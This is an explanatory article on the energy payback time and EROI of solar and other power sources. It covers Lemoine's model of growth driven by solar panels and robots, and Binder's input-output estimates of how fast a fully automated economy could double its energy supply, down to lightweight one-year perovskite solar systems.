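### Payback times for solar, wind, nuclear and gas

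The most recent estimates of solar power's energy payback time agree well. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.0 year for a European rooftop installation with single-crystal silicon panels and 0.8 years with cadmium telluride panels. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives about one year, and a lifetime of about 20 years.

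The figures for the other sources in the table are much older. Those for coal and gas, and the lower EROI for nuclear power, come from the 2002 IEA data.

| Power source | Payback time | EROI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar (European roof) | 1.0 year | about 30 | Stucki and colleagues |
| Solar (general) | about 1 year | about 20 | Philipps and Warmuth |
| Wind | 1.0 year | 20 | Kessides and Wade |
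| Nuclear | 18 to 40 days | 24 to 74 | Kessides and Wade |
| Gas | 33 days | 21 | Kessides and Wade |
| Coal | 55 days | 6 | Kessides and Wade |

The two solar EROIs differ only because one is based on a panel lifetime of 30 years and the other on 20. The EROI for gas is 21. Dividing the plant's lifetime by its payback time would give more than 300, but that leaves out the energy used to extract and deliver gas throughout the plant's life. All these figures exclude the energy in the fuel itself. With payback times this short, energy hardly limits how fast gas or nuclear power can expand. Construction time is a much greater limit. Kessides and Wade assume four years for a gas plant and six for a nuclear one.

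### Why published values disagree

The choice between delivered and primary energy makes the largest difference for an economy that has to power itself. The one-year payback time for solar is measured in primary energy. Stucki and colleagues also report that each kilowatt-hour takes 0.44 MJ of fossil energy to produce. Over 30 years, that adds up to 3.7 times the panels' annual electricity output, so if a joule of fuel counts the same as a joule of electricity, the payback time is 3.7 years.

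In the example where half the output goes to computing, a payback time of 3.7 years would lengthen the doubling time from 18 months to about seven years. At that payback time, the solar industry's growth in 2024 would have taken more energy than the entire solar fleet produced. In an all-electric economy, the doubling time would fall somewhere between 18 months and seven years.

Silicon accounts for less of the embodied energy than its reputation suggests. Based on the figures Stucki and colleagues give for each manufacturing step, turning quartz into finished panels takes about 300 kWh per kilowatt of capacity, most of it as electricity. The panels produce that much in less than four months. The rest of the embodied energy is in components such as the glass, frames, mounting, wiring and inverters.

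Energy payback time also depends on location. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports Fraunhofer ISE's estimates for the same Chinese-made panel, which range from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada. More sunshine shortens the payback time, and Fraunhofer ISE points out that an inefficient local grid does too, because each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity then replaces more fuel. The advantage from an inefficient grid would disappear in an economy that ran only on solar power.

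Some disagreements about payback times come from old data. Louwen and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2005 to 2013 that found average payback times of 3.1 and 4.1 years for the two main kinds of silicon panel. By 2016 the best estimates were close to one year. Manufacturers used about 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2004 and 2 grams in 2024, so a review that averages a decade of studies describes panels they no longer make. In 2026 IEA PVPS published its largest update of solar manufacturing data in over ten years, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS Updates PV Life Cycle Data for Sustainability*, so the current estimates may soon be out of date too.

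Analysts also draw the system boundary in different places. Most studies of coal measure its EROI at the mine, as Scientific American notes, so they count all the heat in the coal, including the large share that a power plant later loses. *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers* (Murphy, Raugei and colleagues, 2022) instead compares energy sources at the point of use. Its method, summarised in Clemson University's *Energy return on investment (EROI) harmonization*, includes the energy spent on extracting, processing and distributing each fuel.

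For solar and wind, the boundary question is mostly whether to count storage. The one-year figure is for panels connected to a grid, where other power plants take over at night. An isolated solar economy would need batteries or have to shut down at night. If storage added six months to the payback time, the doubling time in the example would rise from 18 months to 28. Kessides and Wade warn that some studies of wind power overstate its EROI by leaving out backup capacity.

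An energy return estimate with a wide boundary can still be wrong if its inputs are bad. A 2016 study by Ferroni and Hopkirk found a far lower energy return for solar than other recent work had. Louwen and colleagues object that the study greatly overestimated the energy needed to make panels and underestimated their output and lifetime.

### The net energy cliff and the minimum EROI

On the net energy cliff, a small further fall in EROI requires many more mines, wells or panels. An energy sector that is not growing has to produce 200 units of energy to supply 100 units for other uses at an EROI of 2, but 1,100 units at an EROI of 1.1.

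Growth raises the energy return on investment (EROI) at which net energy starts to fall steeply. A solar fleet with an EROI of 25 that doubles every 18 months has half its output left after supplying the energy for its own expansion, the same share as a static energy sector with an EROI of 2.

Researchers who worry about the net energy cliff point to the falling energy return on investment (EROI) of fossil fuels. The State University of New York's College of Environmental Science and Forestry (SUNY-ESF, 2012) reported to the British government that the EROI of every major fossil fuel except coal had fallen substantially. Companies use the easiest deposits first, and later ones take more energy to reach.

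Lemoine lists the main estimates of the minimum EROI a society needs. Charles Hall and his colleagues suggested 5 in 2009, and Hall and Klitgaard put it at around 10 in 2012. Fizaine and Court suggested 11 in 2016, and Brandt argued for a minimum between 1.1 and 15 in 2017.

These numbers can't all describe the same threshold. In a static economy, an EROI of 5 still leaves 80% of the energy for other uses, and whether that is enough depends on how much energy people need and how efficiently they use it. The threshold also depends on where the analyst measures EROI. A society might need oil with an EROI of 10 at the well to have an EROI of 5 by the time the fuel reaches a lorry.

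Lemoine, who models energy and economic growth together, raises the more basic objection that EROI depends partly on companies' choices. If energy becomes cheap, a mining company may replace workers with machines that use more of it. Its EROI then falls even though energy is not scarce. In Lemoine's simulations, an economy can shrink for lack of energy while its EROI is still above the critical level, or grow while its EROI falls towards that level. A falling EROI is therefore weak evidence that a society is near the cliff.

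The same disagreement affects forecasts for renewable energy. Two analyses that Lemoine cites put the EROI of an entire renewable energy system at around 5, compared with 20 to 30 for solar panels alone. Other researchers think the EROI of renewables is already fairly high and will keep rising as the technology improves. Several studies also predict that building the new system would temporarily leave less energy for everything else during the transition. This is Pearce's cannibalism applied to the whole economy, and it depends on how fast countries build as well as on the final EROI.

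An automated economy would have no universal minimum EROI either, because the requirement would depend on how much of its output went to computing, how fast it grew and how quickly its power sources paid back the energy used to build them. If computing took half the output and the economy was not growing, an EROI of 2 would be enough. To double every 18 months with a payback time of one year, the economy would need an EROI of 25. If the payback time were six months, an EROI below 4 would support the same growth.

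## Can solar panels and robots sustain economic growth by themselves?

Solar panels and robots could in principle sustain economic growth by themselves if robots could do all the work of making both. *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, a draft paper by the economist Derek Lemoine, shows that such an economy could keep growing without any new inventions, as long as its panels and robots were productive enough and it never ran out of places to put the panels. The energy payback times of today's panels would not prevent this, but robots that can do all the work don't exist yet.

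### Energy in a standard growth model

Economists often study long-run growth with the Solow-Swan model, in which output depends on labour and on capital, such as machines and buildings. People save part of the output to build more capital. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so without technical progress output per person eventually stops growing.

Lemoine adds energy *E* to labour *L* and capital *K*:

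$$Y = A\,L^{0.7}K^{0.25}E^{0.05}$$

The exponents are the values Lemoine uses in his simulations. Doubling energy alone raises output by 3.5%, and doubling all three inputs doubles it. *A* stands for technology, which he mostly holds constant to see whether energy alone can cause growth, and the answer depends on where the energy comes from.

| Energy source | Example | Long-run output per person without technical progress |
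|---|---|---|
| Harvested | Wood and crops | Falls |
| Mined | Coal | Stays constant |
| Tapped | Oil and gas | Stays constant or falls |
| Manufactured | Solar panels | Stays constant, falls or grows |

Wood and crops need land, which is fixed in supply. As the population grows, each person has less land, and extra workers can only partly make up for that. Unless technical progress is fast enough to offset this loss, people get steadily poorer.

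A coal mine needs miners and machines for as long as it operates. If the population doubles and there is enough coal in the ground, twice as many people can work twice as many mines, so energy and output per person stay constant. The energy supply can't grow faster than the population, because mining always needs workers, but in this case even very slow technical progress is enough to raise incomes.

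Drilling an oil well takes labour, capital and energy. After that, underground pressure pushes the oil out, and extra workers don't produce more oil. If energy is essential to drilling and each well yields too little, keeping energy per person constant would take more energy than all the wells produce. Output per person then shrinks, as people who warn of a net energy cliff fear. Output per person can also shrink when wells are too productive. If cheap energy can replace labour and capital in drilling, companies drill faster than they find new deposits. In Lemoine's simulations, output per person falls by about 0.3% a year in this case, compared with 0.03% a year when the wells yield too little.

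Solar panels also need most of their inputs at the start, but people make them in factories instead of finding them underground. Because there are no deposits to run out, very productive panels can lead to lasting growth. Lemoine thinks coal and oil may have been necessary steps toward solar panels, because an economy that ran on wood might never have become rich enough to make them.

### EROI over a single year

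Lemoine's conditions for growth use an unusual definition of EROI:

$$\text{EROI} = \frac{\text{energy invested} + \text{change in energy supply}}{\text{energy invested}}$$

For solar power, the energy invested is what goes into making panels this year, and the change in supply is the rise in annual output, after subtracting what worn-out panels no longer produce. The resulting EROI differs from the lifetime ratio. The fleet from the previous section has a payback time of one year and a lifetime of 25 years, and it puts half its output into new panels. Its lifetime EROI is 25. Its supply grows at a rate of 0.46 a year, so its EROI by Lemoine's definition is 1 + 0.46/0.5, or 1.92. If the fleet only replaced its worn-out panels, its lifetime EROI would still be 25, but its EROI by Lemoine's definition would be 1.

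Suppose that a share *s* of all energy goes into making panels, that the population grows at a rate *n*, and that energy per person grows at a rate *e*. Total supply grows at *n* + *e*, so

$$\text{EROI} = 1 + \frac{n+e}{s} > 1 + n + e$$

The inequality holds because *s* must be less than 1 to leave energy for making anything besides panels. Lemoine states the inequality for any economy that produces something, but it is true only while total energy supply is growing. If the population grows by 1% a year and energy per person by 2%, EROI must be above 1.03. Half the energy goes into panels if EROI is 1.06, and a tenth does if it is 1.30.

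### Replacing labour and capital with energy

Solar power can drive growth if energy can take over from labour and capital in making panels. Lemoine measures how easily it can do so with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *X* is the combined input of labour and capital and *I* is the energy invested, the number of panels made each year is

$$F = \left[(1-\kappa)X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \kappa(aI)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

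where *a* is the productivity of energy and *κ* is its weight, between 0 and 1. If *σ* is below 1, a factory without workers and machines makes nothing, however much electricity it has. If *σ* is above 1, it can make panels from energy alone. Setting *X* to zero leaves

$$F = a\,\kappa^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}\,I$$

so twice as much energy makes twice as many panels.

If *T* is the energy payback time of panels made in this way, and a share *λ* of them wears out each year, energy supply grows at *s*/*T* − *λ*. This is the growth formula from the previous section, with *λ* in place of one divided by the lifetime. For the economy to choose this path, Lemoine requires the productivity of energy and panels together to pass a threshold. Written in terms of the payback time, his condition is

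$$\frac{1}{T} > (\lambda+n)\left(\frac{\lambda+\rho}{\lambda+n}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. With panels that last 25 years, population growth of 1%, a discount rate of 1.5% and *σ* = 2, the payback time must be below about 16 years. Energy per person then grows at 1/*T* − *λ* − *ρ*. A payback time of five years would give 14.5% a year.

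Real panels pay back much faster than that, but *T* here is for a factory in which electricity has also replaced the workers and machines. Such a factory is hard to imagine, since electricity can't melt glass without a furnace. Lemoine cites one estimate of the elasticity for mining, where drilling and digging raise the same question. It is 0.42, with a lot of uncertainty.

If the elasticity is below 1 for solar panels too, output per person can at best stay constant without technical progress. It would shrink only if the panels took very long to produce as much energy as was used to make them. Keeping energy per person constant takes a share *T*(*n* + *λ*) of all energy, where *T* is this payback time. The share is 5% for a payback time of one year and 18.5% for 3.7 years, which is the payback time if a joule of fuel is counted the same as a joule of electricity. It reaches 100% only at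 20 years.

### Robots that make panels and robots

Robots offer a more plausible way to remove the need for human labour. In this version of the model, robots and energy make the panels, and they also make more robots. Lemoine allows robots and energy to have different weights in each kind of production. With equal weights, the equations are

$$E = QR$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = a\sqrt{pB \times uE} - \lambda R$$

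$$\frac{dB}{dt} = b\sqrt{(1-p)B \times vE} - \Psi B$$

The first line gives the energy supply, where *R* is the number of panels and *Q* is the energy each one delivers per year. The second line gives the growth in panels. A share *p* of the *B* robots works in panel factories, which use a share *u* of the energy, and a share *λ* of the panels wears out each year. The third line gives the growth in robots. The remaining robots use a share *v* of the energy to make new ones, and a share *Ψ* of all robots wears out each year. *a* and *b* measure how productive the two kinds of factory are.

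Dividing the second equation by *R* and the third by *B* gives the growth rates:

$$\frac{1}{R}\frac{dR}{dt} = aQ\sqrt{pu}\sqrt{\frac{B}{E}} - \lambda$$

$$\frac{1}{B}\frac{dB}{dt} = b\sqrt{(1-p)v}\sqrt{\frac{E}{B}} - \Psi$$

If energy grew faster than the number of robots, *B*/*E* would fall and panel production would slow down for lack of robots. If robots grew faster, *E*/*B* would fall and robot production would slow down for lack of electricity. In the long run both must therefore grow at the same rate, *g*. Moving the wear to the left and multiplying the two equations makes *B* and *E* cancel out:

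$$(g+\lambda)(g+\Psi) = aQb\sqrt{p(1-p)uv}$$

The right-hand side is largest, at *aQb*/4, when half the robots and half the energy go to each kind of factory. But that leaves no energy for anything else. Lemoine's people also want to consume something now, and their number is growing. For energy per person to grow, he finds that

$$aQb > 4(\rho+\lambda)(\rho+\Psi)$$

Better panels, better robots and longer lifetimes all make this easier to satisfy.

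Suppose *aQb* is 1 (an invented value), panels last 25 years and robots last five. Energy per person then grows at about 37% a year and doubles in 22 months. If the robots last only one year, growth falls to 16%. If they last a week, as in the case that worries Timothy B. Lee, this economy would shrink, because growth would require *aQb* to be above 11.

Real panels would probably pass the threshold easily if robots could do all the work. A robot that lasted three years would add only about four days to a panel's payback time, by the rough estimate in the previous section. Solar manufacturing is also a good candidate for automation. Lemoine quotes the manager of a Florida panel factory as saying that visiting officials thought it was probably the most automated factory in the state.

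Output grows much more slowly than energy in this model, because people still make all the final goods. With Lemoine's exponents, output per person grows a fifteenth as fast as energy per person, so 37% growth in energy gives about 2.5% growth in output. If robots replaced people in the rest of the economy too, as they would in a self-sustaining AI economy, output could grow as fast as energy.

### Why EROI is a poor guide to prosperity

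Because EROI depends partly on companies' choices, better panels can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged in Lemoine's model. When people make the panels and output per person is constant,

$$\text{EROI} = 1 + n\left(\frac{aQ}{\chi}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

where *χ* is Lemoine's threshold for *aQ*. Suppose an invention doubles the energy that each panel delivers. If *σ* is one half, manufacturers can't replace much labour and capital with energy, and the part of EROI above 1 rises by 41%. If *σ* is 1, they use just enough extra energy to cancel the improvement. If *σ* is 2, they use so much more that the part above 1 halves. Patience also affects EROI. People who care more about the future invest in panels with a lower return, so their economy has a lower EROI with the same technology.

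EROI can also be low when energy is abundant. In one of Lemoine's simulations, panels are twice as productive as the threshold requires and energy can replace labour and capital. Output per person grows by 0.2 to 0.3% a year, and energy grows much faster. Yet EROI falls to about 1.05, close to the 1.01 that the economy needs just to keep up with its population. By Lemoine's formulas, about 90% of the energy goes into making panels.

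An economy above that level can still get poorer, as the simulated oil economy with poor wells did. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year and total energy by only 0.5%, with a quarter of the energy going into new supply. EROI is then 1 + 0.005/0.25, or 1.02, but each person has less energy every year.

EROI is also limited as a measure for robots because Lemoine counts only the energy that goes into panels as invested. In the example with 37% growth, EROI is about 1.77, but including the energy that goes into making robots lowers it to about 1.39.

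### Growth models that leave energy out

Other economists had already shown that machines could cause endless growth by reproducing, but they mostly took the machines' electricity for granted. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews this work. In the simplest case, machines can do everything that people can, and their number grows at a rate *sA* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year. For example, if *A* is 1, *s* is a half and *d* is a tenth, the number of machines grows by 40% a year. The formula is the same as for a fleet of solar panels, with *A* in place of 1/*T*. However, the machines can grow at this rate only if they have enough power.

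Trammell and Korinek model natural resources, including energy, as a fixed input called land. If land receives 5% of income, the economy grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, so technical progress of 1% a year would give 20% growth. Without technical progress, growth would eventually stop. In Lemoine's model, the economy can grow without it because people can make more solar panels, whereas they can't make more land.

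Trammell and Korinek don't expect resources to become a hard limit soon, partly because resources receive less than 5% of income. That small share is weak evidence about energy, because in a formula with an exponent of 0.05, halving the energy supply lowers output by only 3.4%, but a robot with half its electricity would lose far more of its output. They acknowledge that estimates of how easily other inputs can replace energy are often low over short periods, though higher over longer ones. They also consider an economy in which machines can't make up for a lack of resources, where output eventually grows only as fast as people find ways to get more out of each resource.

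Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, work out when robots can reproduce without human help. In one of their examples, making robots takes machines and labour, and either people or robots can do the labour. Even with unlimited machines, a unit of human labour can make at most two units of robot services. If a robot does a fraction *ν* of a person's work, one unit of robot services can make at most 2*ν* units, so robots can reproduce without people only if *ν* is above one half. In that case, if some households are patient enough, income per person grows without limit, even without technical progress. Otherwise, making robots always takes human labour, so robots get more expensive as wages rise, and automation stalls.

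Lemoine compares Ray and Mookherjee's condition to an energy return on investment (EROI) for robots, because each robot has to lead to more than one new robot. But Ray and Mookherjee's model leaves out energy. With a fixed supply of electricity, many of the new robots would soon stand idle, even if each could build two more. In Lemoine's model, sustained growth therefore requires panels and robots to be productive enough together, since a shortage of either limits the growth of both.

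### What endless growth would require

Lemoine assumes that there is always room for another panel, which he thinks will be approximately true for a long time. Fast growth would shorten that time. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, find that the time until demand exhausts all the energy available on Earth, including sunlight, is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Demand growing at 37% a year would reach that limit about 12 times sooner than demand growing at 3%. The solar economy would then be in the same position as the economy that runs on wood, with a fixed area to share among a growing population.

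The model also leaves out mineral scarcity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a maximal solar build-out on Earth would need 20 billion tons of copper, but argues that material shortages probably wouldn't stop growth much before that point.

Growth also stays at a constant rate only if ten times as many robots, using ten times as much energy, make exactly ten times as many panels. If they made slightly fewer, growth would slow and eventually stop. Lemoine points out that every model of constant growth needs an exact relationship of this kind.

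The equations for robots also overstate how far robots can replace energy. With the square roots above, four times as many robots could make the same number of panels with a quarter of the energy. A real factory can save some energy by using better machines, but melting a tonne of glass takes a minimum amount of heat, however many robots the factory has.

The people in Lemoine's model are also very willing to put off consumption. In the example with 37% growth, they put about 98% of their energy into panels and robots. An economy that kept half its energy for computing and other uses would grow at about 24% a year.

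Lemoine circulated a version of the paper in May 2025, but the quantitative section was still unfinished in December, with placeholders for the results. He plans to combine coal, gas and solar power in one model and study how their EROIs affect growth and climate change.

The solar figures in the simulations also need correcting. Lemoine defines EROI over one year, but the average of 7.75 he takes from earlier research appears to be a lifetime ratio. With population growth of 1%, using it this way implies that panels pay back the energy used to make them in about 36 days, roughly a tenth of the real time. He also assumes that only 0.5% of panels wear out each year, because a working panel loses output at that rate, so the average panel in the model lasts 200 years. With a payback time of one year and a lifetime of 25 years, EROI by his definition would be 1.2. The propositions hold for any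 of these values, but the simulated paths of output and EROI would change.

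## How fast could an automated economy rebuild its own energy supply?

In theory, an automated economy could double its energy supply about every 16 days if it used solar panels made of thin plastic film that lasted only a year. With today's panels and factories, each doubling would take at least 17 months. Both figures are minimum doubling times for an economy in which robots do all the work and everything they make goes into growth. Nobody has built such an economy, even on a small scale.

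### Earlier designs for self-reproducing industry

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that would mine lunar soil and build copies of itself. The first factory would weigh about 100 tonnes, run on solar cells and take about a year to copy itself. The designers thought it might be easier to send the factory's computer chips from Earth, and they called such parts "vitamins".

In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed something similar for deserts on Earth. Small robots would run on electrified ceramic tracks between fields of solar cells, and the system would extract silicon, iron, aluminium and other common elements from the soil at high temperatures. They did not work out everything the system would need.

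Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, start from existing industry instead. They tentatively estimate that with today's physical technology, and plenty of AI to direct the work, the number of robots could double roughly once a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. They expect growth to speed up as robots become easier to make, with the growth rate doubling after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. They use animal populations to guess at the ultimate limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

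A reader of Davidson and Hadshar objected that solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, which rules out doubling much faster than that. Another replied that no law of physics requires a year, since duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. Energy payback time does limit the speed of doubling, but the one-year figure describes a heavy panel built to survive outdoors for decades. The limit therefore depends on how much less energy a different design would take to make.

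### How input-output tables give a growth rate

The most detailed answer is the series *The AI industrial explosion* by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder starts with input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was right to within a couple of percentage points (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

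An economy with only two industries can show the method. One makes machines, including solar panels and robots, and the other uses panels to generate electricity. Each machine takes half a unit of electricity to make. The machine industry uses one machine for every machine it produces in a year, and the power industry uses two machines for every unit of electricity it supplies in a year.

Write *m* for the number of machines made each year and *e* for the electricity supplied. If all the electricity goes into making machines, *e* is half of *m*. If both industries grow at a continuous rate *g*, the new machines must be just enough to expand both stocks at that rate:

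$$m = g(m + 2e) = g(m + m) = 2gm$$

So *g* is 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles in about 17 months. Half the new machines go to the power industry and half to the machine factories. If a tenth of all machines wore out each year, *g* would fall to 0.4 a year.

The energy payback time in this economy is one year, because supplying one unit of electricity a year takes two machines, each of which took half a unit of electricity to make. Energy payback alone would allow a growth rate of 1 per year. The economy grows only half as fast because it also has to expand its machine factories. If supplying electricity took no machines, growth would rise to 1 per year, limited only by the machine factories.

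Once robots do all the work, every input is something that the economy can make. With 400 industries the calculation has the same form:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the equipment it must replace and *B* the equipment it holds. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate *g* that such an economy can reach and the mix of industries that achieves it.

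*The AI industrial explosion* adds two industries, robots and computing, to automate the work. A $30,000 robot working almost around the clock replaces about four workers. A server with eight AI chips replaces about 130, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain. That assumption could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, but the results are not very sensitive to it. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year.

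### What limits growth with today's technology

Human workers also need offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Without these, and with factories running day and night, Binder's maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, a doubling in about seven months. If the economy runs entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the maximum falls to 0.48 a year.

| Industry | Payback time today | Payback time if all-electric and solar |
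|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

An industry's payback time here is how long its equipment takes to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace that equipment, counting what its suppliers use as well. In the all-electric economy, power generation has by far the longest payback time, at 1.57 years. That alone would limit the growth rate to 0.64 a year, and the needs of the other industries lower it to 0.48.

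The 1.57 years falls between the estimates of one year and 3.7 years for today's panels, which count fuel and electricity differently.

Energy matters less in the economy that burns fossil fuels. Making all its energy free would raise growth only from 1.15 a year to about 1.5. Steel, machine tools and other industries that make equipment would then limit growth. The economy has to expand all its industries together, so it grows much more slowly than any one of them could alone. Machine-tool makers, for example, could in principle double their output in under three weeks.

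The 1.15 figure also leaves out construction time. *The AI industrial explosion* includes the time needed to build and ship things, and gives a growth rate of 0.88 for a similar economy. That rate assumes no waiting for permits and every job done as fast as the best on record.

Older ways of making things could speed up growth further. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne of steel, which suits an economy with cheap robot labour. The series' central estimate for growth is between 1 and 2 a year, based on choosing the best methods from five years between 1947 and 2017 and using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

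All these rates describe an economy that has already been reorganized for growth. Machinery makes up 17% of output in the fastest-growing mix, compared with about 1% in the United States today. *The AI industrial explosion* also models the transition between these two mixes and finds that energy is the slowest essential industry to expand, because it is already large and needs so much equipment. After full automation, energy output would take about four years to double, then a little over two to double again.

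### The least energy it takes to make materials

A power source takes less time to generate the energy used to build it if manufacturers use less energy per kilogram of material, or if the design uses fewer kilograms. Thermodynamics limits the first option. Separating aluminium from the oxygen in its ore takes at least 29 MJ per kilogram of metal, the Gibbs free energy of the reaction. Smelters use about 54 MJ, so even a perfect smelter would save less than half. For iron, the minimum is 6.6 MJ per kilogram, and the best plants use about twice that.

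Decades of engineering have barely changed these ratios. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, and that equipment takes energy to build.

The theoretical minimum can also be a poor guide to actual energy use, as it is for copper. Most copper ore contains sulphur, and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper requires, so the minimum is below zero. Producing copper takes about 37 MJ per kilogram in practice, largely because a mine has to dig up and grind about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

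Producing every material in a solar power system with the theoretical minimum energy would shorten the system's energy payback time by a factor of three or four. Shortening it from 1.57 years to a few days would also require using much less material.

### A solar power system that lasts one year

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it last for decades, but such a long life is worth very little in an economy that doubles every few weeks. Binder therefore designs a system to last one year and makes every part as light as possible.

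The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it over the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One layer captures visible light and the other captures the infrared that passes through the first. These layers account for only about 7% of the energy needed to make the film. Nearly half goes into the plastic around them, and most of the rest goes into coatings that keep out water.

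At a sunny site, each square metre receives about 200 watts averaged over day and night. If the film converts 25% of this and the system loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers 40 watts. The film takes about 4.1 MJ to make and install, so its payback time is

$$\frac{4.1 \times 10^{6}\ \text{J}}{40\ \text{W}} \approx 102{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 28 hours.

Delivering that electricity where and when factories need it takes more energy than making the film. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare. The converter raises the voltage for a long-distance line of aluminium wire on steel towers. The payback time for a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres adds up as follows.

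| Part of the system | Embodied energy per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Storage | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The system stores energy in iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let it rust again as they discharge. These batteries return only about 55% of the electricity used to charge them, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, so the system needs extra panels. But iron ore takes very little energy to produce, and a lithium-ion battery contains about ten times as much material for the same storage.

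Batteries also reduce the aluminium needed for a long power line. Without them, the line has to carry the whole day's electricity during daylight. The energy lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current. If the current rises and falls with the Sun, its average square is π²/4, or about 2.5, times that of a steady current delivering the same energy, so keeping losses the same takes 2.5 times as much aluminium. At 1,000 kilometres, adding batteries shortens the payback time from 12.3 days to 10.4, but at short distances it lengthens the payback time. If the factories were next to the panels and shut down at night, the payback time would be only 1.7 days.

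A system that lasts a year and takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it has an EROI of about 35, higher than most estimates for today's solar panels. If the economy stopped growing, replacing the whole system every year would take only about 3% of the system's energy output, plus the energy needed to keep the factories going.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4-day figure includes the energy that goes into the panels but not the energy used to build the smelters, kilns and trucks that make and move them. In a slow-growing economy, this equipment lasts for decades, so building it adds very little to the energy needed per panel. It adds more in a very fast-growing economy, because most factories are new and the energy used to build them has been spread over fewer panels.

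Binder measures this with a breakeven time for each kind of plant, the time it must run before the energy embodied in its products equals the energy used to build it. A light aluminium smelting cell designed for one year's use would take 2.6 terajoules (trillions of joules) to build. In that year it would make about 810 tonnes of aluminium embodying 62 terajoules, so it would break even after 16 days.

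If the economy grows at a rate *λ* per day, the average age of its equipment is 1/*λ* days. A plant with a breakeven time of *τ* days therefore multiplies the energy needed to make its product by 1 + *λτ*. At a growth rate of 0.05 a day, a smelting cell adds 0.05 × 16, or 80%, to the energy needed to make aluminium.

Binder makes this calculation for 36 processes. The table lists the four that add the most. Its last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding.

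| Process | Contribution to payback time (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Product (days²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon power switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| All 36 processes | 10.4 | 15 (average) | 154 |

The full payback time is then 10.4 + 154*λ* days. The fastest possible growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so

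$$\lambda(10.4 + 154\lambda) = 1$$

The solution is *λ* = 0.054 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Without the factories, the doubling time would have been about seven days.

Silicon switches account for about 1% of the direct energy but 11% of the factory term, because chip factories take so much energy to build compared with what passes through them. In an economy that needed large numbers of advanced chips, a much larger share of energy would go into building these factories.

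### Adding the delays

The economy also has to use the energy before the new panels start working. Energy used *ℓ* days early could have gone into something that was already producing, so in an economy growing at rate *λ* it counts as *e*^(*λℓ*) times as much. For the panels, lines and batteries, the wait averages only about 2.4 days, much of it for installation and sunrise. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy.

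Factories take longer to build. Binder allows two to three weeks for most of them and up to five weeks for aluminium smelters and porcelain kilns, whose linings crack if they heat up too quickly. Including all these delays, the doubling time for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage is 16 days.

| Design | Payback time, panels and grid only | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
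|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that the mines, factories and assembly plants are all in one place. Even if materials spent 12 days in transit between each step and the next, none of the four designs would take much more than a month to double.

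Two or three weeks is a very short time to build a factory. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest large projects on record, took 168 days. If every plant took that long and used its energy evenly over the construction period, Binder's equations would give a doubling time of about a month. Binder also gets about a month by assuming no construction delays but as much equipment as today's industries use. Heavier factories and slow construction together would lengthen the doubling time to roughly two months. The 16-day figure therefore depends on optimistic assumptions about factories, but even under much less favorable ones, the doubling time would still be a few months.

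### What nobody has tested

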